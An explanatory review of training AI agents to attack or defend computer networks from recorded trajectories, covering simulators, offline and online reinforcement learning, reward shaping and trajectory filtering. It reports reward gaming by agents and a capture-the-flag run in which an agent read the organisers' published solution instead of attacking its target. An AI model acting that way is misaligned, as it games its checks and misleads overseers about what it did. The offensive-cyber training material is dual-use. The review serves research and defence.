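# Training AI agents on recorded attack trajectories: offline and online reinforcement learning, and transfer to real networks

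## Background: attack trajectories, simulated networks and two ways of learning

Researchers use machine learning to train software agents that break into computer networks or defend them. An agent here is a program that observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Some agents learn from recordings of earlier intrusion attempts. Others learn by making their own attempts, usually in a simplified model of a network or on a copy built from virtual machines, and almost never on a network in everyday use. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical score for its actions and gradually learns to choose those that score well.

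### Why anyone trains an attacker

The most straightforward reason to train agents to attack networks is penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) points out that experienced testers are scarce and that tests are slow and costly. Testers have plenty of tools for single steps, but a person still has to decide which step comes next. Software that made this decision could let a firm test itself routinely. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) pursued this goal by trying a planning method on the test suite of a commercial product.

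Defenders also need an attacker to practise against. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists. In the usual setup it describes, a "blue" agent guards the network, a "red" agent attacks it, and "green" agents sometimes stand in for ordinary users. The red agent typically follows a fixed strategy. Hicks, Bates and colleagues argue that a blue agent trained only against a crude, predictable attacker will be brittle and have little success in a real deployment. *Trident* (2026) supports this, at least in simulators. Its attacker, built around a trained language model, erased more than 99% of the reward that existing defenders earned in one simulated network, and it learned to avoid decoys without being instructed how.

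Laboratories and governments have another purpose, to find out how capable a model could become in the wrong hands. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model on capture-the-flag tasks (security exercises that end when the player finds a hidden string) before releasing it for anyone to download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that others have trained. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest test network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

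### A network of three machines

An intruder who gains access to one machine on an unfamiliar network does not know which other machines exist, what software they run or which passwords work on them. Each action takes time and may yield information, access or nothing.

Picture an invented office network. Desk is a workstation, and the agent starts there with an ordinary user's access. Share is a file server that Desk can reach. Vault holds the records that count as the goal, and only Share can reach it. The agent has four kinds of action:

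- look around, which reveals what the current machine stores and which machines it can reach;
- try a credential, which tests a stored login on a reachable machine;
- move, which shifts the agent to a machine where a login has worked;
- reach the goal, which opens the records and is possible only on Vault.

Desk stores two logins, A and B. One of them is out of date, and nothing on the machine shows which. Share stores a third login, C, which opens Vault. Every action costs 1 point and success earns 100, much like the scoring that Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, gave their own attacker. Suppose that B is the live login and the agent guesses wrong:

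| Step | What the agent knows from its last action | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is on Desk | Look around | −1 |
| 2 | Share is reachable; Desk holds logins A and B | Try A on Share | −1 |
| 3 | A fails | Try B on Share | −1 |
| 4 | B works | Move to Share | −1 |
| 5 | It is on Share | Look around | −1 |
| 6 | Vault is reachable; Share holds login C | Try C on Vault | −1 |
| 7 | C works | Move to Vault | −1 |
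| 8 | It is on Vault | Reach the goal | +99 |

The rewards add up to 92. A lucky first guess would have saved a step and brought 93.

This table is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's observations, actions and rewards in one attempt. The attack path is only the chain of steps that leads from the foothold to the goal, here from Desk through Share to Vault. The failed login at step 2 is therefore part of the trajectory but not the attack path. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, such as "try A first, and B if A fails". It is usually a neural network.

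### The formal model

Researchers call a problem of this shape a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Notation varies a little from paper to paper, but the model and its aim fit on one line:

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle S,A,P,R,\Omega,O,b_0,\gamma\rangle,\qquad \pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

- $S$ is the set of states. A state is everything true of the network at one moment, including facts hidden from the agent, such as which login is live.
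- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
- $R$ is the reward function, which gives the points for each action, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $b_0$ is the initial belief, a probability for each possible state at the start. In the example it puts one half on "A is live" and one half on "B is live".
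- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The example uses 1, so that all points count equally.
- $\pi$ is a policy, and $\pi^{*}$ is the best one: the policy with the highest expected total reward over an attempt of at most $T$ further steps.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself. According to *NASimJax* (2026), it therefore has to act on the history of its observations or on a belief that summarizes them. When A fails on Share, the belief changes from one half each to certainty about B.

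An attacker can also use its beliefs to decide when to stop. Sarraute and colleagues give an example where success adds 100 to the reward and each action subtracts 10. An attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of 10, so it is worth making. But if a related attempt has just failed, that is evidence that a shared protection is switched on. The chance of success then drops to about 5%, the expected value turns negative, and the best policy is to give up on that machine. A planner that assumes full knowledge of the network cannot reason this way and has to run every scan beforehand.

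The number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each machine can be in twenty conditions, ten machines have about ten trillion combinations. Sarraute and colleagues found that exact methods do not scale to large networks, so they solved the problem for one machine at a time and combined the solutions. Reinforcement learning avoids the full calculation by estimating from experience which actions lead to reward. Much of the earlier work in penetration testing also avoided the problem of hidden information by letting the agent see the whole network. Simon and colleagues hid part of the network again and found that agents that kept some record of past observations learned up to four times faster than the alternatives.

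### From simulator to production network

What "try a credential" involves depends on where the agent does it.

In a simulator, the three machines are entries in a table. The program looks up whether B fits Share and returns the answer. It has no running login service and no users, so it can reproduce only the logic that its designers wrote down. But simulators are fast. *NASimEmu* (2023), which pairs a simulator with a matching set of virtual machines, keeps the simulated network in memory and can run many copies in parallel.

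In an emulated network, virtual machines or containers run real software in isolation. A login goes to a real login service, which takes time to answer, may fail for reasons unrelated to the password, and writes a real log entry. The network still has no human users, so on the eight-machine testbed in *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), programs imitate people browsing the web, querying databases and copying files. The defender acts every five seconds, so a 100-step attempt lasts about eight minutes.

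A cyber range, in the narrower sense, is a large emulated network for exercises. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly to include simulated platforms, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses. An emulated range has a more lifelike layout than a small emulated network, and it runs real software for a fictional organisation.

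Only a production network has real users, data and defenders, but a wrong action there can lock a colleague out of an account. An agent takes many wrong actions during reinforcement learning, which is why Hicks and colleagues call a simulator the standard way to train a defender. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) add in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that training takes thousands to millions of rounds, each from a known starting state, and nobody can reset a working network that often.

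Du and Kiekintveld describe these environments as a ladder, rising from unrealistic ones that need few resources to realistic ones that need many. Transfer is the extent to which skill learned in one environment holds in another, and zero-shot transfer means that the agent gets no further training in the new environment. The vocabulary can mislead, because Du and Kiekintveld use "operational networks" to mean emulated ones, as they explain. "Sim-to-real", a phrase that Nack and Bastian (2024) trace to robotics and self-driving cars in *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques*, often refers to transfer to an emulated network too. In the transfer experiment of Li and colleagues, for example, the "real" network ran on virtual machines.

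### Copying, learning from records, learning by doing

Imitation is the simplest use of a recording. Training makes the policy more likely to do what the recorded agent did, given the same observations. For language models, this is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Rewards are used only to choose which trajectories to copy. A policy that imitates the actions in the table above will learn the route to Vault, but it will also learn to try A before B, only because one attempt happened to go in that order. Imitation's weakness is distribution shift, the difference between the situations the policy was trained on and those it meets in use. One unfamiliar result can put the policy in a situation that no recording covers.

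Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recordings, with no new interaction, but it uses the rewards to judge the actions. Suppose one recorded agent gets from Desk to Share quickly and then makes no progress before time runs out, while another wastes time on Desk but goes straight from Share to Vault. Neither recording is worth copying whole, but offline learning can in principle combine the good half of each. However, it cannot find out what an action would have done if no recorded agent took it, and a method that overestimates the value of untried actions will favour them.

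In online reinforcement learning, the current policy makes new attempts during training, and their results update the policy before it makes the next ones. Training therefore tries out actions that the policy wrongly favors and can show that they fail. The attempts have to be scored, commonly by a verifier, an automatic check that an attempt reached its goal. On the three-host network, it would confirm that the agent had opened the records. Online training can be slow. Li and colleagues needed 7 to 20 days to train an attacker in their emulated network, mostly because real actions and resets are slow. In a simulator that they generated from recordings of that network, average training times for three algorithms ranged from about 6 to 26 minutes. These times exclude making the recordings, which at first took roughly as long as training in the emulated network would have.

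That experiment also blurs the line between the two ways of learning. The agent practised online, but in a world made of recordings.

### Two kinds of agent

The literature uses the word "agent" for two different designs. The older one is a small neural network that takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input and chooses from a fixed set of actions. A defender of this kind may receive little more than one bit per machine, indicating whether a compromise has been detected there. The attacker that Li and colleagues trained chose among sixteen actions, spread over discovery, credential access, privilege escalation and lateral movement, and began with no knowledge of the network or of what the actions did. Oesch and colleagues note that changing the number of inputs or actions usually requires complete retraining, so adding a fourth machine to the office network could make a trained policy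 useless. Simon and colleagues partly avoid this problem by padding the input to the size of the largest network they expect.

The newer design is a language model. Surrounding software turns some of the text it writes into tool calls and feeds the output back as the next observation. The model doesn't need a menu of actions, and it starts with whatever its earlier training on human writing taught it about computers. Hicks and colleagues see the lack of such prior knowledge as an advantage of reinforcement learning, since attackers exploit the assumptions people build into their systems. But the contrast is less sharp than this, because a language model can also be trained with reinforcement learning, as the attacker in *Trident* was. Still, an agent that starts with no knowledge needs a different amount of practice than a pretrained language model, and its recordings contain menu choices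 rather than pages of text, so a finding about one design is weak evidence about the other.

### What is in dispute

It is not yet clear how much an agent can learn from recordings alone. Recordings are easy to reuse and put no live system at risk, but they cover only what someone happened to do. Li and colleagues recorded ten days of random play, but the data were too limited to generate a simulator in which an attacker could learn the best policy. Recordings of a single session in which an agent was training were enough. If this holds more widely, how much an agent can learn depends heavily on who made the recordings and how varied they are.

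The disagreement over simulators is about what they leave out and whether the omissions change which action is best. On the three-host network, the policy "try A, then B" averages 92.5 points. If the real Share blocks Desk after a single failed login, a detail that a simulator could easily lack, the same policy fails half the time, and more practice in the simulator would not reveal the problem. Hicks and colleagues warn of agents that do very well by exploiting such artefacts and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. It is an empirical question whether enough variety in the simulator, or some practice on real software, solves this.

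People also disagree about whether training agents on attacks makes the world more dangerous. General-purpose models can already break into a hardened test network, so a specialised attacker may add little danger. But AISI got that result with safeguards disabled, and a publicly downloadable model trained on attacks would have no safeguards. The answer probably depends on the agent's design and the rung of the ladder. A small policy that picks numbered actions in a simulator cannot affect a real machine unless somebody connects those numbers to working tools, but a language model that has practised with real tools needs no such connection.

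## How a recorded attack becomes training data

What a policy learns from recordings depends on who made them and how the developer prepares them. The developer has to choose a format, attach a reward to each step and decide which attempts to discard, and the policy can learn something nobody intended from any of these choices.

### Four sources of trajectories

The easiest recordings to produce come from an algorithm that walks through a map of an invented network. The security company Dreadnode offers a platform for this called Worlds, and the details here are the vendor's own description. According to the *Worlds* documentation, the platform first generates a graph of machines, services, accounts, weaknesses and the links between them. A sampler then picks actions one at a time until it reaches a goal or runs out of steps. Dreadnode's *Trajectories* page lists several rules for picking: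 choose at random among the actions that apply, explore first and attack later, or prefer actions that bring the goal closer. The sampler needs no language model and can repeat a walk exactly.

To follow the last of those rules, the sampler presumably has to read the map to tell which actions lead towards the goal. An intruder has no map, so a policy that copies such a walk learns good moves without the information used to choose them. The networks are also only as realistic as the generator makes them. Dreadnode explains that they are all synthetic versions of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in an organisation.

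An AI agent can take the sampler's place. In *Agent-mode trajectories*, Dreadnode recommends this to customers who want training data for their own agent, and recommends the samplers to those who want volume. The record then includes the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. The behaviour is more natural, but the results still come from the platform, not a real network. Getting real output requires running real software, and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with hundreds of capture-the-flag tasks. An agent also succeeds often on easy tasks and rarely or never on hard ones, so data from its own attempts leans towards what it can already do.

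People have published thousands of write-ups explaining how they solved a task. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), training on write-ups gives small models attack knowledge that general pretraining does not reliably supply. But a write-up tends to be less complete than a trajectory. Its author usually knows the solution by the time of writing, has little reason to report every wrong turn, and may leave out the reasoning behind each step. *Pentest-R1* (2025) used a program to extract the actions and their results from more than 500 expert walkthroughs, then had a language model invent plausible reasoning for each action.

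The fourth source uses no network. In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays the contestant and another, which has read the write-up, plays the computer. No software runs, so the second model can return results that no real machine would give. But outside security, *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on simulated exchanges raised a small model's score on simulated airline customer service from 16.0 to 47.7. However, Microsoft (2026) built synthetic applications in which agents could practise using a computer, and found that training in shallow ones was worse than no training.

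| Source | Realism | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm on a generated graph | Only what the generator includes | Very low | The sampler's rule, and perhaps its view of the map |
| AI agent's own attempts | Natural behaviour; results as real as the environment | Model time, plus an environment to run | Tasks the agent can already solve |
| Human write-ups | Real tasks and real solutions | Free to collect, laborious to clean | Hindsight; missing dead ends and reasons |
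| Imagined exchange | No check on the results | Model time only | Whatever the imagining model believes about computers |

### One attempt, converted three ways

A raw recording holds more information than a training method will use, and how much of it is kept depends on how the recording is converted into training data. In the format Dreadnode documents, one step can include the action and its category, the output, whether the step failed and why, and what the attacker could see before and after.

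This example uses the same office network as before, where Desk reaches Share, Share reaches Vault and login B is the live one. So that the attempt fits into five steps, a successful login now also moves the agent to the new machine, and the attempt succeeds once the agent is on Vault. This version has no step costs, so the only reward is 1 point for success.

| Step | Action | Result | Inherited label | Discounted return |
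|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look around Desk | Share is reachable; Desk holds logins A and B | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Try A on Share | Fails | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Try B on Share | Works; the agent is on Share | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Look around Share | Vault is reachable; Share holds login C | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Try C on Vault | Works; the agent is on Vault | 1 | 1.00 |

**As an SFT conversation.** The table's first three columns become a dialogue in which the agent writes the actions and the network replies with the results. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded text more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

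$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i m_i\,\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 if the network did. The network's output therefore serves as context, but the model is not trained to produce it. Without this loss masking, much of the training would go into predicting machine output. During use, the model might then invent a reply from Share and continue as though the login had worked.

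The mask separates the agent's text from the network's output, but not good actions from bad ones, so the failed login "Try A on Share" counts fully toward the training loss. A developer could set the mask to 0 for that action too and leave it in the dialogue. The model would then learn how to continue after a failed login without learning to make the failed attempt, but someone would first have to identify the unsuccessful actions.

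**As per-step rows.** Offline reinforcement learning often takes its data as separate rows, each with the history so far, the agent's next action and a reward. Dreadnode's *Training integration* page describes a conversion that by default sets each row's reward to the success flag of the whole attempt, though users can replace it. The attempt on Vault succeeded, so all five rows get a 1, and trying the expired login is rewarded as much as trying the live one. With this default, every row in a dataset of only successes has the same reward, so weighting the rows by reward changes nothing and the agent is trained to imitate the recorded actions.

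**As discounted returns.** The third conversion gives each step the reward that followed it, shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{5}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k,\qquad \gamma=0.9$$

The only reward comes at step 5, so step 2 gets $0.9^3\approx0.73$. The steps now have different labels, but the labels still don't identify the dead end. It scores higher than the look around Desk that found both logins, because within one attempt the discount measures only how far a step is from the finish.

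An agent that skipped the dead end and tried B straight away would have had a return of 0.81 at the same point, instead of 0.73. A learning method can use this difference of 0.08 only if the dataset contains both attempts. It should not give the difference too much weight, because nothing on Desk shows which login works. Over many networks where A and B are equally likely to work, the difference averages out to zero, which is right because the agent had no way to choose better.

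### Credit assignment

The credit assignment problem is deciding which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome, and it gets worse as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, puts a typical agent's attempt at 10 to more than 100 turns. When all the actions in a failed attempt share one score, a wrong call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it.

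In principle, the average of an action's inherited labels over thousands of attempts approaches the recorded agents' chance of success after taking it. This works for a small policy with a fixed set of actions, because the same situations recur often. Two language-model transcripts seldom match, so there are fewer labels to average for each situation. Some methods are meant to avoid this problem. *TRACE* (2026), for example, assigns credit to single turns without training a separate scoring model or needing attempts that pass through identical states.

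An experimenter can estimate a step's value more directly by returning the network to its state just before the step, taking a different action and comparing the results. Zhang shows that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate, provided that both branches start from the same full state and continue under the same rules. This is possible with a generated network or a virtual machine, but not with a network known only from a five-year-old write-up, because nobody can restore it.

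Zhang shows that recordings nobody can replay may not be enough to determine which action is better. Suppose the visible history is always the same, the recorded agent chooses between two actions based on a fact missing from the log, and every attempt succeeds. These records are equally consistent with either action being better on average, so no method that uses only the log can determine which one is, however many records it has.

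Attack recordings often come close to this. One case is the sampler with the map, and another is a model that makes its recordings with help from the solution. In CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues gave their agents write-ups as hints when they had them, then deleted the hint text from the recordings. This keeps the answers out of the training data but also removes part of the reason for what the agent did.

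### Sparse and shaped rewards

A reward is sparse if it comes only at the end. The trouble with sparse rewards is that weak agents rarely reach the end. A common training method has the model make several attempts at one task and scores each against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\epsilon}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a success rate of $p$, all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that, for groups of eight, every attempt fails in 66% of groups when the model succeeds 5% of the time, and in 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time.

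One remedy is to reward progress along the way, which researchers call reward shaping, but the agent may then collect these rewards without finishing the task. If the agent earns 0.3 points each time a look around Desk turns up a login, four such looks bring 1.2 points, more than breaking into Vault, and the agent never has to leave Desk. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a classic case from a boat-racing game, where the agent kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar problem in office work, where an agent rewarded for each form field it fills in will fill in fields without submitting the form.

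Repetition is only one way for an agent to get such a reward without making progress. Several of the ready-made shaped rewards in Dreadnode's platform depend on whether tool output matches a pattern, such as text resembling credentials or a sign of higher privileges. An expired password matches as well as a live one, and a page of documentation with a sample password might match too. Because the agent is rewarded for output that only correlates with progress, it will learn in training to produce matches without making progress.

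There is a safe form of shaping, and it dates from 1999. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, Desk has a potential of 0 and Share has a potential of 0.5, then moving to Share adds 0.5 to the reward and moving back subtracts 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other added reward, which includes one-off bonuses, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the problem. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), rewarding each milestone only once stops the agent from collecting the same reward endlessly but can still change which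 route it prefers.

Hu and colleagues deliberately depart from the safe form. Their tasks, mostly in computing and data work, come from a generator that specifies the correct state of the work after every stage and uses it to compute a progress score between 0 and 1. The score falls if the agent destroys finished work, and a stage earns no credit if its prerequisites are missing. A pass earns 1 point and progress adds at most 0.25, so no failed attempt can outscore a successful one. They also try 14 ways of gaming the score on each task and reject the task if any earns credit. In one group of eight failed attempts, one had completed all the work but run out of room before submitting it. A sparse reward would have given that attempt the same score as the other seven.

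All this requires knowing what correct progress looks like. A program that generates an artificial network can also list every route to the goal. On an unfamiliar real network, people can often check only whether the attack reached its goal.

### Choosing which attempts to keep

For SFT, the usual first filter keeps only the successful trajectories. Dreadnode's samplers can do this automatically, so a request for ten trajectories may return four. The filter's quality depends on the verifier, and capture-the-flag tasks seem ideal because checking the hidden string is trivial.

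An agent can produce the right string without carrying out an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,056 attempts by six language models in which the right string had turned up. In 72.9% of them, the agent had obtained the string through an attack. In another 10.9%, it had worked out the answer by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the string was exposed somewhere. In one case, the agent couldn't connect to its target, so it found the organisers' published solution and read the answer there.

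These were test runs, not training data, and the unsupported share varied from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on another. But developers who verify training trajectories by the string alone apply the same check, and Milner and colleagues criticise CTF-Dojo for this. A model trained to imitate the agent in the last example learns to look for the answer sheet. There seems to be no simple way to remove such cases. A keyword search around the place where the string first appeared was useless because it flagged 29.0% of the unsupported attempts and 28.2% of the genuine ones. Milner and colleagues had to reconstruct the whole sequence, and used language models for most of the labelling.

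Without a limit, successful trajectories from easy tasks dominate the training set. CTF-Dojo kept at most two per task and also limited their length, which reduced 1,006 successful trajectories to 486. A sampler that always heads for the goal will keep finding the same few short routes, so more walks through one network may add very little. Microsoft found with its synthetic applications that adding environments kept improving results after adding trajectories no longer did, which suggests spending the effort on more networks.

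**Benchmark leakage.** If a test task, or a write-up of it, gets into the training data, the test measures memory. Zhuo and colleagues therefore excluded from *Cyber-Zero* every write-up from a competition that their benchmarks covered. Checking the dataset doesn't rule out leakage, because the solutions may have been in the underlying language model's pretraining data. Milner and colleagues cite a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in a widely used benchmark and 6.3% in live competitions. Harder live tasks could explain some of that gap. Generated networks have no published solutions to leak, although training and testing on the output of one generator can inflate an agent's scores in much the same way.

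**Conduct.** An agent can reach the goal by a genuine attack and still behave in a way no client would accept, for example by attacking a machine the client had put off limits. A verifier that checks only the final result will pass that attack. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues at Dreadnode, 2025) tested whether a language model could catch such behavior by reading the whole trajectory.

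The rubric for scoring a trajectory is a tree. The top node is the quality of the whole penetration test, and each branch divides into narrower requirements until every leaf is a yes-or-no question. The leaves fall into three categories: whether the agent achieved its objectives, how discreetly and carefully it worked, and how thorough and adaptable it was. A separate run of the judge answers each leaf. Because the trajectories averaged 138 tool calls, the judge needs tools for searching them and taking notes. Each parent node's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

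Caldwell and colleagues tried 13 models as judges on three trajectories from an emulated network of five machines, and compared their answers with those of human experts. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the experts on 85% of the questions. Its F1 score, which combines how often a judge's positive verdicts are right with the share of true positives it finds, was 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for random answers. Grading with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $9 per trajectory. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.74 and cost 82 cents per trajectory.

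Those averages obscure the most important weakness here, which is in judging discretion and care. The best judge overall scored 0.86 on objectives, which ordinary verifiers can often check anyway, but only 0.50 on discretion and care. The cheaper model scored 0.07 in that category and GPT-4.1 scored 0.88, so a developer might use different judges for different questions. Several models had trouble establishing that something had *not* happened. When asked whether the agent had left a forbidden account alone, they looked at a handful of calls, saw no sign of the account and answered yes, with more than a hundred calls unread.

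A judge that is 85% accurate per question is less reliable at filtering whole trajectories. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten answers on a ten-question rubric right only about one time in five. The sample was also small, with three trajectories from one agent, and the experts who graded them had helped to write the rubric. Newer models may well judge better. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using the verdicts as a reward in training, but the agent could then learn to exploit the judge, as with other shaped rewards, and they acknowledge that models can often fool such judges. In penetration testing, good conduct includes discretion, which includes avoiding detection, so a filter that favours discretion will select for quieter attackers as well as more careful ones.

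### What the failures contained

Discarding failed attempts removes the contrast between success and failure that offline reinforcement learning needs. Suppose there are two ways from Share into Vault, and the recorded agents succeeded in 9 of 90 attempts with the first and 9 of 10 with the second. The full record shows success rates of 10% and 90%. After filtering, nine examples of each remain, and a model that imitates them will choose the two equally often. Filtering does favour better actions when the recorded agents tried all the options about equally often, but it cannot correct for differences in how often they tried each one.

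Keeping only successful trajectories also removes hard tasks that no recorded agent solved, as well as attempts in which the right decision was to stop. Sarraute and colleagues' planner gave up on a machine once success became unlikely, but a policy trained only on successful attempts has no example of that decision. Some environments cannot produce such examples. *NASimJax*, for instance, generates only networks whose goal the agent can reach. Dreadnode's samplers, by contrast, accept unreachable goals, and the company recommends using the resulting failures as negative examples.

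Failed runs are useful only to a training method that takes account of the reward, because imitating them would teach a model to fail. A failure can also come from a defect in the environment, the task or the verifier. Microsoft's *Echoverse* project therefore reviews each graded run twice, once for the model's mistakes and once for these defects, and its developers repair the environment before they attribute a failure to the model. The agent that read the published solution shows why the order matters. A network fault had made its target unreachable, so an honest attempt would have failed. A filter for successes would have discarded that attempt and kept the run in which the agent read the solution.

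## The case for learning from recordings

Training on a recorded attack cannot break anything, because the policy takes no actions while it learns. This matters most for operational networks, where live practice would be most realistic but, as Du and Kiekintveld note, every interaction has a cost.

People can also inspect recordings before a model learns from them. For CTF-Dojo, two of the researchers read a random fifth of the trajectories to check that no wording from the write-ups used as hints remained in the agent's reasoning. Nobody can review an online learner's experience before training, because it doesn't exist yet. One set of recordings can train many models. Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned eight models from three families on the same 9,464 *Cyber-Zero* trajectories, and all eight improved. Training also tends to be stable, because the data stay the same while the policy changes.

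The strongest argument for recordings is that they can show an agent successful attacks it would rarely find by chance. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) tested agents in a simulator where an attacker has to find data and smuggle it out. An agent that acted at random succeeded in 41% of attempts on a small network whose shortest solution takes five steps, but in only 5% on a network with an extra layer of servers, where the shortest solution takes eight. An online learner that starts from random play would see few successes on the second network and fewer still on a deeper one, whereas a single expert recording contains the whole sequence of steps.

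### Copying what worked

Researchers call the imitation of recorded actions behaviour cloning, and SFT is the form it takes for language models. The usual variant copies only the successful attempts:

$$\min_\theta\;-\sum_j w_j\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,t}\mid h_{j,t})$$

Here $a_{j,t}$ is the action at step $t$ of attempt $j$, and $h_{j,t}$ is the history before it. The weight $w_j$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Setting every weight to 1 gives plain cloning.

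Filtering can make a clone more successful than the agents it copies. In the earlier example of two ways from Share into Vault, with success rates of 10% and 90%, the recorded agents succeeded in 18% of attempts overall. A clone of their successes would succeed in 50%, but a learner that compared the two rates would always take the better way and reach 90%. A clone is also exposed to distribution shift, since each small mistake can lead to more.

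### Joining two recordings

Offline reinforcement learning can find a route that appears in no recording. Take the office network again, but leave out the expired login, so that Desk holds only login B. A successful login moves the agent to the new machine, every action costs 1 point, and arriving on Vault earns 100. There are two recordings:

- In the first, the agent starts on Desk, finds B and uses it to reach Share. It then goes back to Desk for no good reason, and time runs out after it has looked around there again.
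- In the second, from a separate test, the agent starts on Share, finds login C and uses it to enter Vault.

Neither recording goes from Desk to Vault. A filter for successes would discard the first one, and the resulting clone would have no example of what to do on Desk.

Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, instead estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses well afterwards. It repeatedly applies this update to the recorded steps:

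$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation, $s'$. With $\gamma=1$, and considering only recorded actions for now, the values settle as follows:

| Situation | Action | Recording | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Desk, nothing known | Look around | First | 96 |
| On Desk, B known | Try B on Share | First | 97 |
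| On Desk, B known | Look around again | First | 96 |
| On Share, C not yet found | Go back to Desk | First | 96 |
| On Share, C not yet found | Look around | Second | 98 |
| On Share, C known | Try C on Vault | Second | 99 |

A policy that always takes the highest-valued action looks around Desk, tries B, looks around Share and tries C. It reaches Vault in four steps and earns 96 points. Researchers call this stitching.

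The two halves meet on Share, and the method works only if the learner treats reaching Share in either recording as the same situation. A language model has to generalise between the two transcripts to do this, because only one includes a history on Desk. The stitched route can also fail because of facts hidden from the learner. For example, if someone changed login C after the second recording, the last step will fail.

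### Why untried actions look too good

The table leaves out every action that no recorded agent took. For example, neither recording shows an agent on Share trying login B on Vault. A neural network trained to estimate $Q$ still produces a number for that action, and no data point corrects it. If the number is 150, the maximum in the update selects it. Reaching Share then seems worth 150 points, and the error spreads back to Desk.

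Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner cannot correct the error, because it cannot try the action and see it fail. The update can use an overestimate even when the estimates are not too high on average. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good, and the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest estimate, which the update uses, will be about 15 points too high on average.

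Conservative Q-learning, the method in that paper, adds a penalty to training:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

$D$ is the set of recordings, $\mu$ is a distribution over the actions the current policy favours, and $y$ is the usual target, the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The last term fits $Q$ to that target. The first part lowers the values of the favoured actions and raises the values of the recorded ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The two effects roughly cancel for an action that is both favoured and common in the recordings. The value of an action that is favoured but unrecorded only goes down, so trying B on Vault would lose its 150 points.

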